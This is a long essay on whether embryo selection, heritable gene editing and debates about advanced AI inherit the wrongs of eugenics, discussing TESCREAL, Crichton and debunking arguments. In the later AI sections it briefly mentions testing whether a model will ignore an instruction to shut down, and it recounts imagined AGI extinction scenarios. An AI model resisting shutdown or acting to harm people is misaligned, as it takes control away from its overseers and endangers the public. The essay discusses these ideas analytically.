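The practices that critics compare with eugenics start with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs in a dish and a few grow into usable embryos. Embryo selection means testing some cells from each embryo and choosing which one to transfer to the womb. Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that any resulting child can pass on to later generations.

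Genetic testing is reliable for some conditions. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that prenatal tests can detect an extra chromosome as early as the tenth week of pregnancy, and that other tests find the single mutation behind a disease such as sickle cell anaemia. IVF clinics use the second kind on embryos when the parents know they carry such a mutation.

The American company Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reported that the service cost $5,999 when the company announced it. Height and intelligence are polygenic, meaning that many genes each have a small effect on them. A company adds up the known effects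 to score each embryo.

A rough formula gives the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of choosing one at random:

gain = σ × Eₙ × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation (15 points for IQ), and R² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. Eₙ is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws usually lies above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula divides by two because siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary less than strangers' scores do. With a score that predicts 5% of the variation in IQ, the expected gain from ten embryos is about 3.6 points. Doubling R² to 10% raises the gain only to about 5.2.

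Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the expected gain over a random choice is only about half that. The real gain is probably smaller still, because these genetic scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers, and many couples have far fewer than ten embryos. It is also an average, so a particular couple may gain nothing.

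No company yet sells embryo editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and he spent three years in prison. On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli of Columbia University and colleagues, one of them from Nucleus, posted results from a technique called base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) reports that the team edited genes that affect cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin without the chromosome damage that earlier methods caused. The team did not start any pregnancies. Their paper calls clinical use "premature", in a passage quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such work. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein,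 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease, was still testing its technology on cells in September.

One obstacle to embryo editing is that the tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure about the rest. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who would pass a single-gene disease to all their embryos. Other couples could avoid the disease just by choosing among their embryos. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, concluded in a talk that editing embryos is useful only for enhancement, and mentioned taller and smarter babies. But enhancing intelligence would probably require changing many genes, which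 nobody has shown how to do. Berry thought a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy abroad within two years. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that the safety research would take much more than a decade.

### Which feature made eugenics wrong

In the columns that Hesse used for analogies, the claim that these practices are eugenics looks like this:

| | Eugenics (source) | Embryo selection and editing (target) |
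|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | ranked inherited traits as better or worse | rank or alter inherited traits |
| | intervened in reproduction | intervene in reproduction |
| | relied on a new science of heredity | rely on a new science of heredity |
| Known differences | states often decided | parents decide |
| | many victims were living people | acts on embryos |
| Inferred similarity | gravely wrong | wrong for the same reason |

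The last row depends on what made eugenics wrong. Cavaliere finds that critics say genetic selection shares the features that made eugenics wrong, while defenders say it lacks them. But both sides often leave those features vague or take them only from the Nazi period. Four explanations of what made eugenics wrong come up repeatedly, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Feature blamed | In eugenics | In embryo selection and editing | Does the criticism carry over? |
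|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | courts ordered sterilisation | no law compels parents, but others may press them | not as law, perhaps as pressure |
| False science | "feeble-mindedness" treated as one inherited trait | sound for single-gene disease, weak for IQ | to some products |
| Contempt for certain people | Holmes's "imbeciles" | disputed | disputed |
| Aim of improving a population | openly stated | rare among parents, present among some promoters | to those promoters, if the aim itself is wrong |

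One way to test each explanation of what made eugenics wrong is to imagine the history without the feature it blames. If Virginia had offered Carrie Buck sterilisation and accepted a refusal, much of the wrong would have disappeared, which suggests that coercion mattered a great deal. False science mattered less. Even if Buck had carried a gene for low intelligence, few people now would think the state was entitled to sterilise her. A critic who blames false science has a good argument against selling exaggerated IQ predictions, but not against testing for sickle cell disease.

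Rabbi Joseph Ekstein founded Dor Yeshorim in 1983 to make Tay-Sachs and other inherited diseases rarer among Jewish families by checking whether couples are genetically compatible before they marry. Like eugenics, it aims to improve the health of a whole group, but it sterilises nobody and relies on accurate tests. Anyone who finds it acceptable can't hold that this aim alone made eugenics wrong. Wilkinson (2006), in *Eugenics, embryo selection, and the Equal Value Principle*, draws this distinction between objections to eugenic ends and objections to the means of achieving them.

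Most parents who choose an embryo are thinking about their own child, but some promoters of the practice are thinking about humanity as a whole. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the testing company Genomic Prediction, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that historians would remember it as part of the moment "when humans seized control of their own evolution as a species". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose organisation convened the meeting, told Undark that he thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation could prevent it. The comparison with eugenic aims fits these two men much better than it fits a couple trying to avoid cystic fibrosis.

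### Veit and colleagues against Wilson

In 2018 the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly published *Defending eugenics*, which Robert Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Western Australia, criticised severely the following year. In *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* (2021), Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, including Peter Singer and Nicholas Agar, replied that the dispute over the word was hindering discussion of the ethics. They wrote that calling a practice "eugenics" often substitutes for an argument. They reject state sterilisation and murder outright, but they define eugenics broadly, as an attempt to influence the genetic heritage of a child or a community for the better. By that definition, nearly everyone accepts some eugenics. For example, many pregnant women test for Down's syndrome, and many countries forbid cousins to marry. Following Agar, they distinguish eugenics from slavery, which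 is wrong in every instance. They call eugenics "morally problematic", meaning that some instances are good and others bad.

*You're probably a eugenicist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with the case of Patrick Stübing, a German who went to prison for a sexual relationship with his sister. Three of their four children had serious health problems. According to the essay, anyone who supports laws against incest because of the genetic risk is a eugenicist.

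In *Eugenics offended*, Wilson (2021) agreed that people can use the word "eugenics" to shut down discussion, but accused his opponents of confusing matters by leaving out most of what eugenics was. It was an idea and also a worldwide social movement that aimed to change the balance of traits in the population. Its methods included sterilisation, bans on interracial marriage and the removal of children from their families, none of which is genetic enhancement. He also rejected the claim that everyone who approves of prenatal testing is a eugenicist, since a woman may want a test to protect her own health or to plan for a disabled child.

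Wilson is right about this, and Stübing's case supports him. German judges defended the incest law on genetic grounds, but also as a way to protect families and sexual self-determination, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that combination of reasons. A person can support the law without caring about heredity. But Wilson's fuller description does not show that embryo selection is eugenics, and he says in a footnote that the description leaves the boundaries open. He also grants that some aspects of eugenics may be philosophically defensible.

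Much of the disagreement therefore concerns definitions, and each definition is harmless if used consistently. Under the broad definition, embryo selection is plainly eugenics, but so is Dor Yeshorim, and calling them eugenics doesn't show that either is wrong. Under the historical definition, the word is a condemnation, so critics must first show that embryo selection shares what was wrong with the movement. An argument fails if it uses the broad definition to apply the word and the historical one to condemn. It is also a mistake to assume that someone who accepts one practice under the broad definition accepts the others. A reader can accept the incest law without supporting payments to educated women for having children, though the essay classes both as eugenics.

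### Wilkinson on "eugenics talk"

The philosopher Stephen Wilkinson asked whether people could agree to avoid the word "eugenics" before they had settled the ethics of genetic selection. In 2005 he interviewed academics, campaigners and health professionals in Britain. One campaigner used the word at every opportunity because of its "nasty connotations", while a health professional avoided it because "it suggests Nazis before we even start to consider the issues".

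Wilkinson (2008), in *“Eugenics talk” and the language of bioethics*, examines five possible reasons for avoiding the word "eugenics". The first is that it has bad consequences, but opponents of embryo testing will welcome the hostility it creates. The second is that it offends doctors. This objection depends on whether the offence is reasonable, and so on whether they are practising eugenics. The two sides dispute the same question when someone raises the third objection, that the word is false. The fourth is that the word misleads people, but speakers can often deal with that by defining their terms, and "justice" and "autonomy" also have contested definitions.

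Wilkinson thinks the fifth reason is the most likely to persuade both sides. Highly emotive language can bypass a listener's reasoning, as gruesome photographs do in campaigns against abortion, and changing people's moral beliefs this way fails to respect their autonomy. An obvious reply is that "genocide" is even more emotive, yet people are right to use it for genocide. Wilkinson's conclusion leaves room for such uses. He objects to the word "eugenics" when it replaces thought, but allows it when a speaker wants to shock a complacent audience into thinking. A listener can ask which feature of eugenics the speaker has in mind.

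### Pressure without a state

Many disability scholars think the usual defence of embryo selection, that parents choose freely, takes too narrow a view of coercion. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, whom Cavaliere quotes, describes a "eugenic logic" that aims to "eliminate disability and, by extension, disabled people from the world". The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that much of the hardship of disability comes from how society treats disabled people, and that prenatal tests encourage parents to reject a future child because of a single trait. Neither argument depends on government compulsion. Denmark began offering screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women in 2004, and within two years the number of babies born with the condition had fallen by about half, although no law required the test or an abortion.

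That fall does not by itself show that parents were pressured, since free choices could have produced it. Better evidence would be how the choice is presented to parents. *You're probably a eugenicist* offers a little such evidence, although its author favours such testing. During her pregnancies, doctors routinely provided genetic counselling and non-invasive prenatal testing, and nobody asked whether she wanted them. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use gene editing reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and could change a future child's skin colour. The parent might find the idea abhorrent but still feel obliged to do it.

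Defenders have two good replies. First, the essay points out that if it were wrong to reduce the number of disabled people, it would be hard to explain why pregnant women should avoid alcohol. Second, people can support both testing and disabled people, as in Israel. One of Veit's co-authors has type 1 diabetes and supports preventing it, though he concedes that prevention would leave him with fewer people who share his condition and weaken the incentive to improve its treatment. These replies answer the claim that selection is always an insult to disabled people, but not the complaint about pressure, because a parent may have good reason to take a test and still deserve a real chance to refuse it. Social pressure is also much weaker than a court order, which Carrie Buck had no way to refuse.

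### How critics use the word now

People of very different politics now use the word "eugenics" against embryo companies. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), reporter Rob Stein said that several bioethicists regarded the revival of embryo editing as today's version of eugenics. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* of "consumer eugenics" that turns human embryos into commodities. Eugenics in 1927 did not involve buying and selling embryos, so the history adds little to that objection. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices* describes a call by geneticists for their field to address its eugenic legacy, prompted partly by companies that score embryos for IQ.

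In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, Ball (2026) applies the word to Nucleus "in the literal sense of 'good genes'". In that sense, the embryo screening for single-gene diseases offered by Britain's National Health Service is also eugenics, and Ball sees little wrong with that screening. His objections to Nucleus do not depend on the label. He says the predictions are unproven, the price will widen inequality, and slogans such as "Have your best baby" make parents who decline seem negligent.

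The history does add something to the last complaint, which identifies a weaker form of the coercion that made sterilisation laws wrong. Researchers could test this complaint by looking for insurers who charge more after parents refuse a test, or couples who choose IVF only because they fear blame for conceiving without it. A government that found such pressure could restrict the advertising or ban selection for IQ while still letting parents test for sickle cell disease. Britain already forbids selection for traits like intelligence, but Ball doubts that the rules would stop parents from insisting on a particular embryo at home after having their embryos scored abroad.

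## Eugenics in the debate over artificial intelligence

Embryo selection and eugenics both concern which traits the next generation inherits. AI changes nobody's genes, so critics who compare it with eugenics need a different connection. Some say that the people who build or fear advanced AI took their ideas from eugenicists and still share their attitudes. Others point out that eminent scientists and judges once believed in eugenics, and conclude that the public should distrust experts who announce a new crisis. The best-known version of that argument is about climate change, but it would apply equally well to AI. People often treat the two arguments as one, although historical evidence could settle much of the dispute about where the ideas came from without showing how often experts are wrong.

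### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. AGI is roughly a system that could do most mental tasks at least as well as people. The table draws on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper.

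| Movement | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | people should use technology to transform their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | self-improving AI will soon transform the world beyond recognition | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | humanity's descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
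| Rationalism | people can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | effects on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else | MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

The claimed line of descent begins with Galton's movement, which Gebru and Torres call the first wave of eugenics. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who soon became president of the British Eugenics Society, adopted the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself. Later, genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation by individual choice. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave and include modern transhumanism in it. Transhumanists then helped to found or shape the other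 movements. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became one of the founders of longtermism.

The last step connects these movements to AI companies through people and money. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and backed DeepMind. Companies controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, invested $500 million in Anthropic. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion, Gebru said she had expected an indirect connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

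Jaiswal (2025), summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they also claim the prejudices of first-wave eugenics are still "pervasive" among these movements, along with an obsession with IQ. Their examples include messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100.

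The paper criticises both people who fear AGI and people building it. Torres says the two camps share a vision of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and some people seem to hold both views at once. Elon Musk, for example, signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own AI company a few months later.

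Most of the harms the paper describes are already happening. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, which they cannot do for a system that is meant to do everything. In 2022 Meta advertised a language model called Galactica for tasks including summarising papers and solving mathematical problems, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced nonsense that sounded authoritative. Very large models also use a lot of energy and learn from data that nobody has properly checked. Talk of thinking machines distracts from the companies responsible and from their workers, such as the Kenyans who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. A company that calls its work "AI safety" can also present itself as protecting humanity while building the technology it warns about.

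Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages, is the sort of project they want to protect. Its chief technology officer said that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made Lesan obsolete, although the two companies' large models performed poorly in those languages.

The argument about testing does not depend on any knowledge of Galton. Eugenics enters through a causal claim. On its *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the thesis as saying that the values behind AGI come from eugenics, and that "as a result" discriminatory attitudes remain widespread and the systems harm marginalised groups. But ordinary commercial motives could explain low wages and hasty releases just as well, and plenty of companies with no interest in transcending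 humanity pay their contractors badly. Galactica is an awkward example for the thesis because Meta's chief AI scientist at the time was LeCun, who has long mocked fears of an AI apocalypse.

### When origins count as evidence

Other critics have drawn stronger conclusions from this history. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the influence of these movements undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on Gebru and Torres's genealogy to argue that the humanity these movements hope to liberate leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

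The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog calls reasoning from such origins the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM*, his reply to a Twitter thread by Torres and a magazine article on the subject, says Torres traces all the movements to eugenics because a eugenicist popularised the word "transhumanism" and transhumanists mixed with other movements. By that logic, he says, guilt could be passed on indefinitely, and a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make him a eugenicist too. He also objects to grouping the movements together, since an opponent of democracy could likewise group it with fascism and communism under the name "demotism" and then blame democracy for what the other two did.

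Bentham's Bulldog is right that a belief's bad origins do not make it false. Modern statistics has closer ties to eugenics than AI research does. Galton developed correlation to study heredity, and Ronald Fisher, who worked out much of the theory of randomised experiments, was a committed eugenicist, yet nobody rejects a drug trial for that reason. Bentham's Bulldog is less convincing when he says that effective altruism has no eugenicists among its founders, because he names Peter Singer as an intellectual source, and Singer joined Veit and others in defending some eugenics, broadly defined.

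The charge of genetic fallacy also does not answer Gebru and Torres's claim that members of these movements hold racist or ableist views today. Such views would be objectionable whatever the movements' origins. It is hard to know how common they are. Torres has described an early article in the project as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", which is a reasonable way to show that a problem exists but a poor way to measure it. A survey that put the same questions to effective altruists and to a comparable group of engineers or academics would be a much better measure.

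A belief's origins count as evidence when it has no other support. For decades, writers repeated the story that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. Researchers eventually traced the story to a 1981 medical journal article that gave no source. Everyone else had copied it directly or indirectly from that article, so once the article proved to be unsupported, there was no reason left to believe the story. If people feared AI only because Yudkowsky or Bostrom had told them to, the history of those two men's ideas would matter in the same way.

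Some people probably do believe it on those grounds. Others offer arguments and experiments that anyone can examine, and a critic has to answer those separately. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are a difficult case for the genealogy because Gebru says neither belonged to the bundle before they began warning about extinction. She suggests that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the issue, and she compares the movement to a secular religion. But people also change their minds in conversation because they hear good arguments. To debunk Bengio's belief, she would need evidence that the conversation would have persuaded him whether or not the argument was sound.

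If a view's origins could discredit it, the views of TESCREAL's critics would be discredited too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their complaints about false prophets of paradise to theological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century.

Gebru and Torres argue that people who think AGI will save humanity and people who think it will kill everyone have the same intellectual ancestors. Any argument that dismisses the fear because of its ancestry therefore applies equally to the hope.

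### Shared assumptions

Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in Asterisk magazine, defends part of the concept. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. An outsider may need a name for these shared assumptions, which insiders no longer notice. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws.

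Brennan objects that Torres treats these assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or colonise space, and some spend their money on malaria nets. Brennan also thinks that much of the dispute about priorities is factual, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion that the disagreement is entirely about what utopia should look like. The factual explanation seems closer to the truth, at least for the many people who have no particular utopia in mind.

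James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In their 2023 article *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they say that the critics imagine a toxic bundle of philosophies promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and they call this style of analysis "always a misleading way to understand the world". They share some of the critics' objections to those elites, but argue that each philosophy also has a progressive wing and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about new technology. They criticised the acronym again in 2025 on the podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times*.

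"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for much of what Gebru and Torres describe. Grants, investments and shared offices are mostly public, and a historian can document a network without claiming that its members plotted in secret. Hughes and Sennesh are more persuasive about politics. If socialists and libertarians can both be transhumanists, transhumanism does not by itself commit anyone to the views of a particular billionaire. But first-wave eugenics also had a large progressive wing, so having one does not prove transhumanism innocent.

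The genealogy is most useful when a technical term still carries old values. Many people use "existential risk" to mean a risk of extinction. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres points out that Bostrom has defined it much more broadly, as anything that would stop humanity from reaching "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a peaceful and contented world that permanently stopped developing new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. A government official who reads that an expert puts existential risk at one in six should find out which definition the expert used and whether the public would share the values behind it.

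### Eugenicists who feared extinction

British eugenicists also used the language of survival loosely. In *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) reviewed a 424-page history of ideas about human extinction by Thomas Moynihan of Oxford, and complained that it never used the word "eugenics". Harper shows that extinction preoccupied eugenicists between the wars. In 1926 Anthony Ludovici wrote that eugenic mating would decide "the survival of human life in a desirable form". In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond told an audience that the biologically unfit poor were like cancer cells, and that society should welcome their extinction. In 1936 Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics.

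These men feared mostly that the wrong people were having children. Ludovici's phrase "in a desirable form" shows this, because it allows a writer to describe the decline of his own class as the end of the species. Harper worries that wealthy funders of existential risk research could make the same mistake and mean people like themselves when they say "humanity".

Harper's conclusions are milder than Torres's. He calls preventing extinction a laudable aim and says he does not want to paint today's researchers as villains. Torres claimed that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe, a description Harper considers hyperbolic. Harper asks researchers to face this history and to look harder at the power of their donors. Both requests are reasonable, and would be even if every warning about AI were correct. People who manage a real danger gain a great deal of authority,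 so it becomes more important whom they intend to protect.

### Crichton and the experts

The novelist Michael Crichton used eugenics to attack scientific consensus. His 2004 thriller *State of Fear*, in which environmentalists stage disasters to frighten the public about the climate, has an essay at the back called *Why Politicized Science Is Dangerous*. It begins by describing an unnamed theory that warned of a crisis and won the support of presidents, Nobel laureates, leading universities and the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations. Readers are likely to think of global warming until Crichton reveals that he means eugenics. He argues that politicians and celebrities are again supporting a theory, foundations are funding it, legislators are acting on it, and its few critics are suffering for speaking out. "I am not arguing that global warming is the same as eugenics," he writes, but he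 insists that the similarities are more than superficial.

Crichton's claim that surprisingly few people objected to eugenics is the least reliable part of his history, and the part that matters most to him. The Catholic Church condemned eugenics, the biologist Raymond Pearl attacked its science in 1927, and the British parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931. Crichton's picture of silenced climate sceptics was no more reliable. Alan Miller noted in *Bad Fiction, Worse Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2006) that a Senate committee had invited Crichton to testify on climate science, and that its chairman had called the novel required reading.

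More seriously, nearly everything on Crichton's list is also true of warnings that proved correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Prestigious institutions took up the warning, newspapers publicised it, and campaigners demanded laws, while manufacturers called the evidence speculative. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase the chemicals down. A reader who applied Crichton's list in 1980 would have dismissed the warning. According to Miller, Crichton objected to the ban, arguing that it deprived poor people of cheap refrigeration.

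The valid warnings in Mazur's review also tended to come from recognised institutions. Experts can also be wrong when they doubt a danger, so anyone who distrusts experts because of eugenics has reason to distrust reassuring experts too. Fisher, who had argued in 1926 that eugenics might save civilisation from decay, spent the late 1950s disputing the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to get the disease.

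Crichton offers one better test, which is whether a claim's terms are defined. He observes that eugenicists never defined theirs, so "feeble-mindedness" could mean anything from illiteracy to epilepsy. Contemporaries could have noticed this without knowing how eugenics would turn out. Molina and Rowland's claim, by contrast, concerned quantities of chlorine and ozone that other scientists could measure. The test gives mixed results for AI. Globaia's guide quotes four definitions of AGI that describe four different machines, which should make people wary of confident predictions about AGI, whether hopeful or alarming. But the claim that a particular model will ignore an instruction to shut down is specific enough for anyone with access to the model to test.

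Critics identified errors in Crichton's own climate science. He emphasized that temperatures fell between 1940 and 1970 while carbon dioxide rose, but Miller explains that sulphates and other particles in the air can offset warming for a time. MIT Technology Review found that he had misreported a National Research Council study, which had said that greenhouse warming might make abrupt climate change more likely. Critics refuted these claims with evidence about the atmosphere, and the history of eugenics did not help either side.

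### The belief and the remedy

The eugenicists' factual claim about national decline was false, and their remedy of compulsory sterilisation was cruel. These were separate failures, because a policy can be wrong even when the danger it addresses is real. Leprosy is infectious, yet Japan kept a law for isolating patients until 1996, decades after drugs could cure the disease, and its sanatoriums sterilised many patients.

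In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog, a character called Beroe says that sterilising people against their will is evil, but that paying talented people to have children would be harmless. Her opponent, Adraste, replies that Galton also favoured a voluntary programme, and that people agreed and then did something horrifying. She blames "smug Western elites overly impressed with their own intelligence", and says she would oppose any other idea with such a record.

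Alexander then discusses Paul Ehrlich, whose *The Population Bomb* recommended that the United States help India sterilise every man with three or more children. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," Ehrlich wrote. In 1975 the Indian government declared an emergency and gave state officials sterilisation quotas. Officials withheld salaries and driving licences from people without a certificate, and police picked up poor men at railway stations. By Alexander's figures, about eight million people underwent the operation in two years, probably fewer than half of them willingly. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations provided much of the money. Yet hardly anyone thinks this discredits environmentalism, and Beroe accuses Adraste of a double standard.

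Alexander overstates Ehrlich's role in the Indian sterilisation campaign, because India had promoted sterilisation since the 1950s and was setting targets before Ehrlich's book came out. The comparison still works, because it doesn't depend on who had the idea first. A person can condemn the Indian campaign, believe that Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong, and still think that some other environmental warning is right. Judgements about eugenics and AI are separate in the same way.

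By the end, Beroe concedes that past atrocities should make people wary of acting in similar ways, even when a calculation seems to favour it. But she says this wariness should rarely extend to speech or belief, because a society that bans ideas loses its ability to correct itself. Alexander says he agrees with her. Indian history partly supports this view. The government censored the press during the emergency, but in 1977 it held an election, and voters angry about the sterilisations helped to remove it.

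This caution applies to some proposals about AI. Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build forbidden systems, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres finds this alarming. Brennan answers that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres, who also supports a moratorium, has not explained how to enforce one without threatening force. Brennan has a point, but some ways of enforcing a treaty are much easier to reverse than others. If the danger proves imaginary, a country can lift an export ban but cannot undo a bombing, just as surgeons could not count on reversing the Indian operations.

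The same caution applies to companies. A developer who thinks AGI has a real chance of killing everyone, but builds it anyway for its benefits, is imposing a drastic remedy on people who never agreed to it.

### Evidence about AI itself

Neither argument helps estimate how dangerous AI is, because the history of eugenics would be the same whether advanced AI turned out to be harmless or fatal.

Torres also questions the danger itself in the Truthdig article on AGI and survival. Torres accepts that extinction in the ordinary sense would be terrible, but says that nobody has plausibly explained how AGI could cause it. Bostrom has imagined hidden factories that release nerve gas everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky has imagined microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Torres thinks these stories are far too extraordinary to accept without evidence.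 Believers might reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, could invent methods that nobody can foresee. Torres answers that nobody can then foresee the outcome either. Torres also argues that if even a minuscule chance of extinction deserves attention, the same reasoning would oblige people to pay a mugger who threatened to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe.

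Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades and don't think the chance of disaster is tiny. The objection about methods is harder to settle. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, so ignorance of the method doesn't always make the result uncertain. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of games between strong and weak players, and no such record exists for humanity and a superintelligence.

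## Belief in ghosts and religious prophecy

In late 2017 the online magazine Quillette published *Irrational AI-nxiety*, an essay by a psychologist who argues that people fear AI for much the same reason they fear ghosts. The psychologist traces both fears to a time before laws and courts, when a stranger might kill someone for their food. On this account, people who grew wary at the sight of strange footprints or an abandoned campsite survived more often than those who did not, so natural selection spread the habit. A powerful AI triggers this wariness today, the psychologist argues, because it is also an intelligent outsider.

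Ghosts and aliens are meant to show that the habit extends beyond human strangers. In most ghost stories, dying turns a normal person into a remorseless killer but leaves memory and speech intact. The ghost needs nothing and nobody can injure it, yet it is obsessed with the living. Aliens cross interstellar space to plunder and enslave like human invaders. Even readers who believe in neither enjoy these stories, just as people's palms sweat on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon even though they know it is safe.

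As a debunking argument, this has three steps:

1. People fear AI because they have an evolved wariness of unknown minds.
2. Unknown minds arouse this wariness whether or not they are dangerous.
3. The fear of AI is therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Debunking a fear does not show that the feared thing is safe, so the psychologist needs separate arguments about intelligence and aggression to conclude that there is little cause for alarm.

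### Leopards, triangles and a virtual forest

Psychologists of religion had proposed something like the first step years earlier, to explain belief in gods and spirits. In 2000 Justin Barrett called the proposed mechanism a "hyperactive agent-detection device". The theory depends on false alarms doing less harm than missed threats. Mistaking the wind for a leopard wastes a few seconds of running, but ignoring a real leopard can be fatal. If the second mistake is a thousand times worse than the first, it is better to run whenever the chance of a leopard is above about one in a thousand, even though most alarms may then be false.

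People see minds where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box, and nearly all described characters who chased and fought each other. Finnish researchers found in 2013 that people who believed in religion or the paranormal saw more faces in pictures of scenery and objects than sceptics did. This doesn't show that seeing faces causes the belief, since people who already believe in spirits may look harder for faces.

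The evidence that danger makes people see more agents is weaker. In experiments published in 2019, David Maij and colleagues tried to frighten participants before testing how readily they detected people in ambiguous sights and sounds. On the whole, fear did not make participants report more people who weren't there. In a virtual forest study published the same year by Marc Andersen and colleagues, volunteers who expected to meet someone made more false reports of another presence. If expectation matters more than an inborn tendency to detect agents, a debunker has to ask where people got their expectations about AI. Expectations based on a laboratory's test results may be supported by some evidence of danger, unlike those based on *The Terminator*.

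People do not always fear unknown minds. Mexican families welcome the dead home every November. In the 1950s, several Americans claimed to have met kindly visitors from Venus, although the psychologist says that delusions about aliens are generally fearful.

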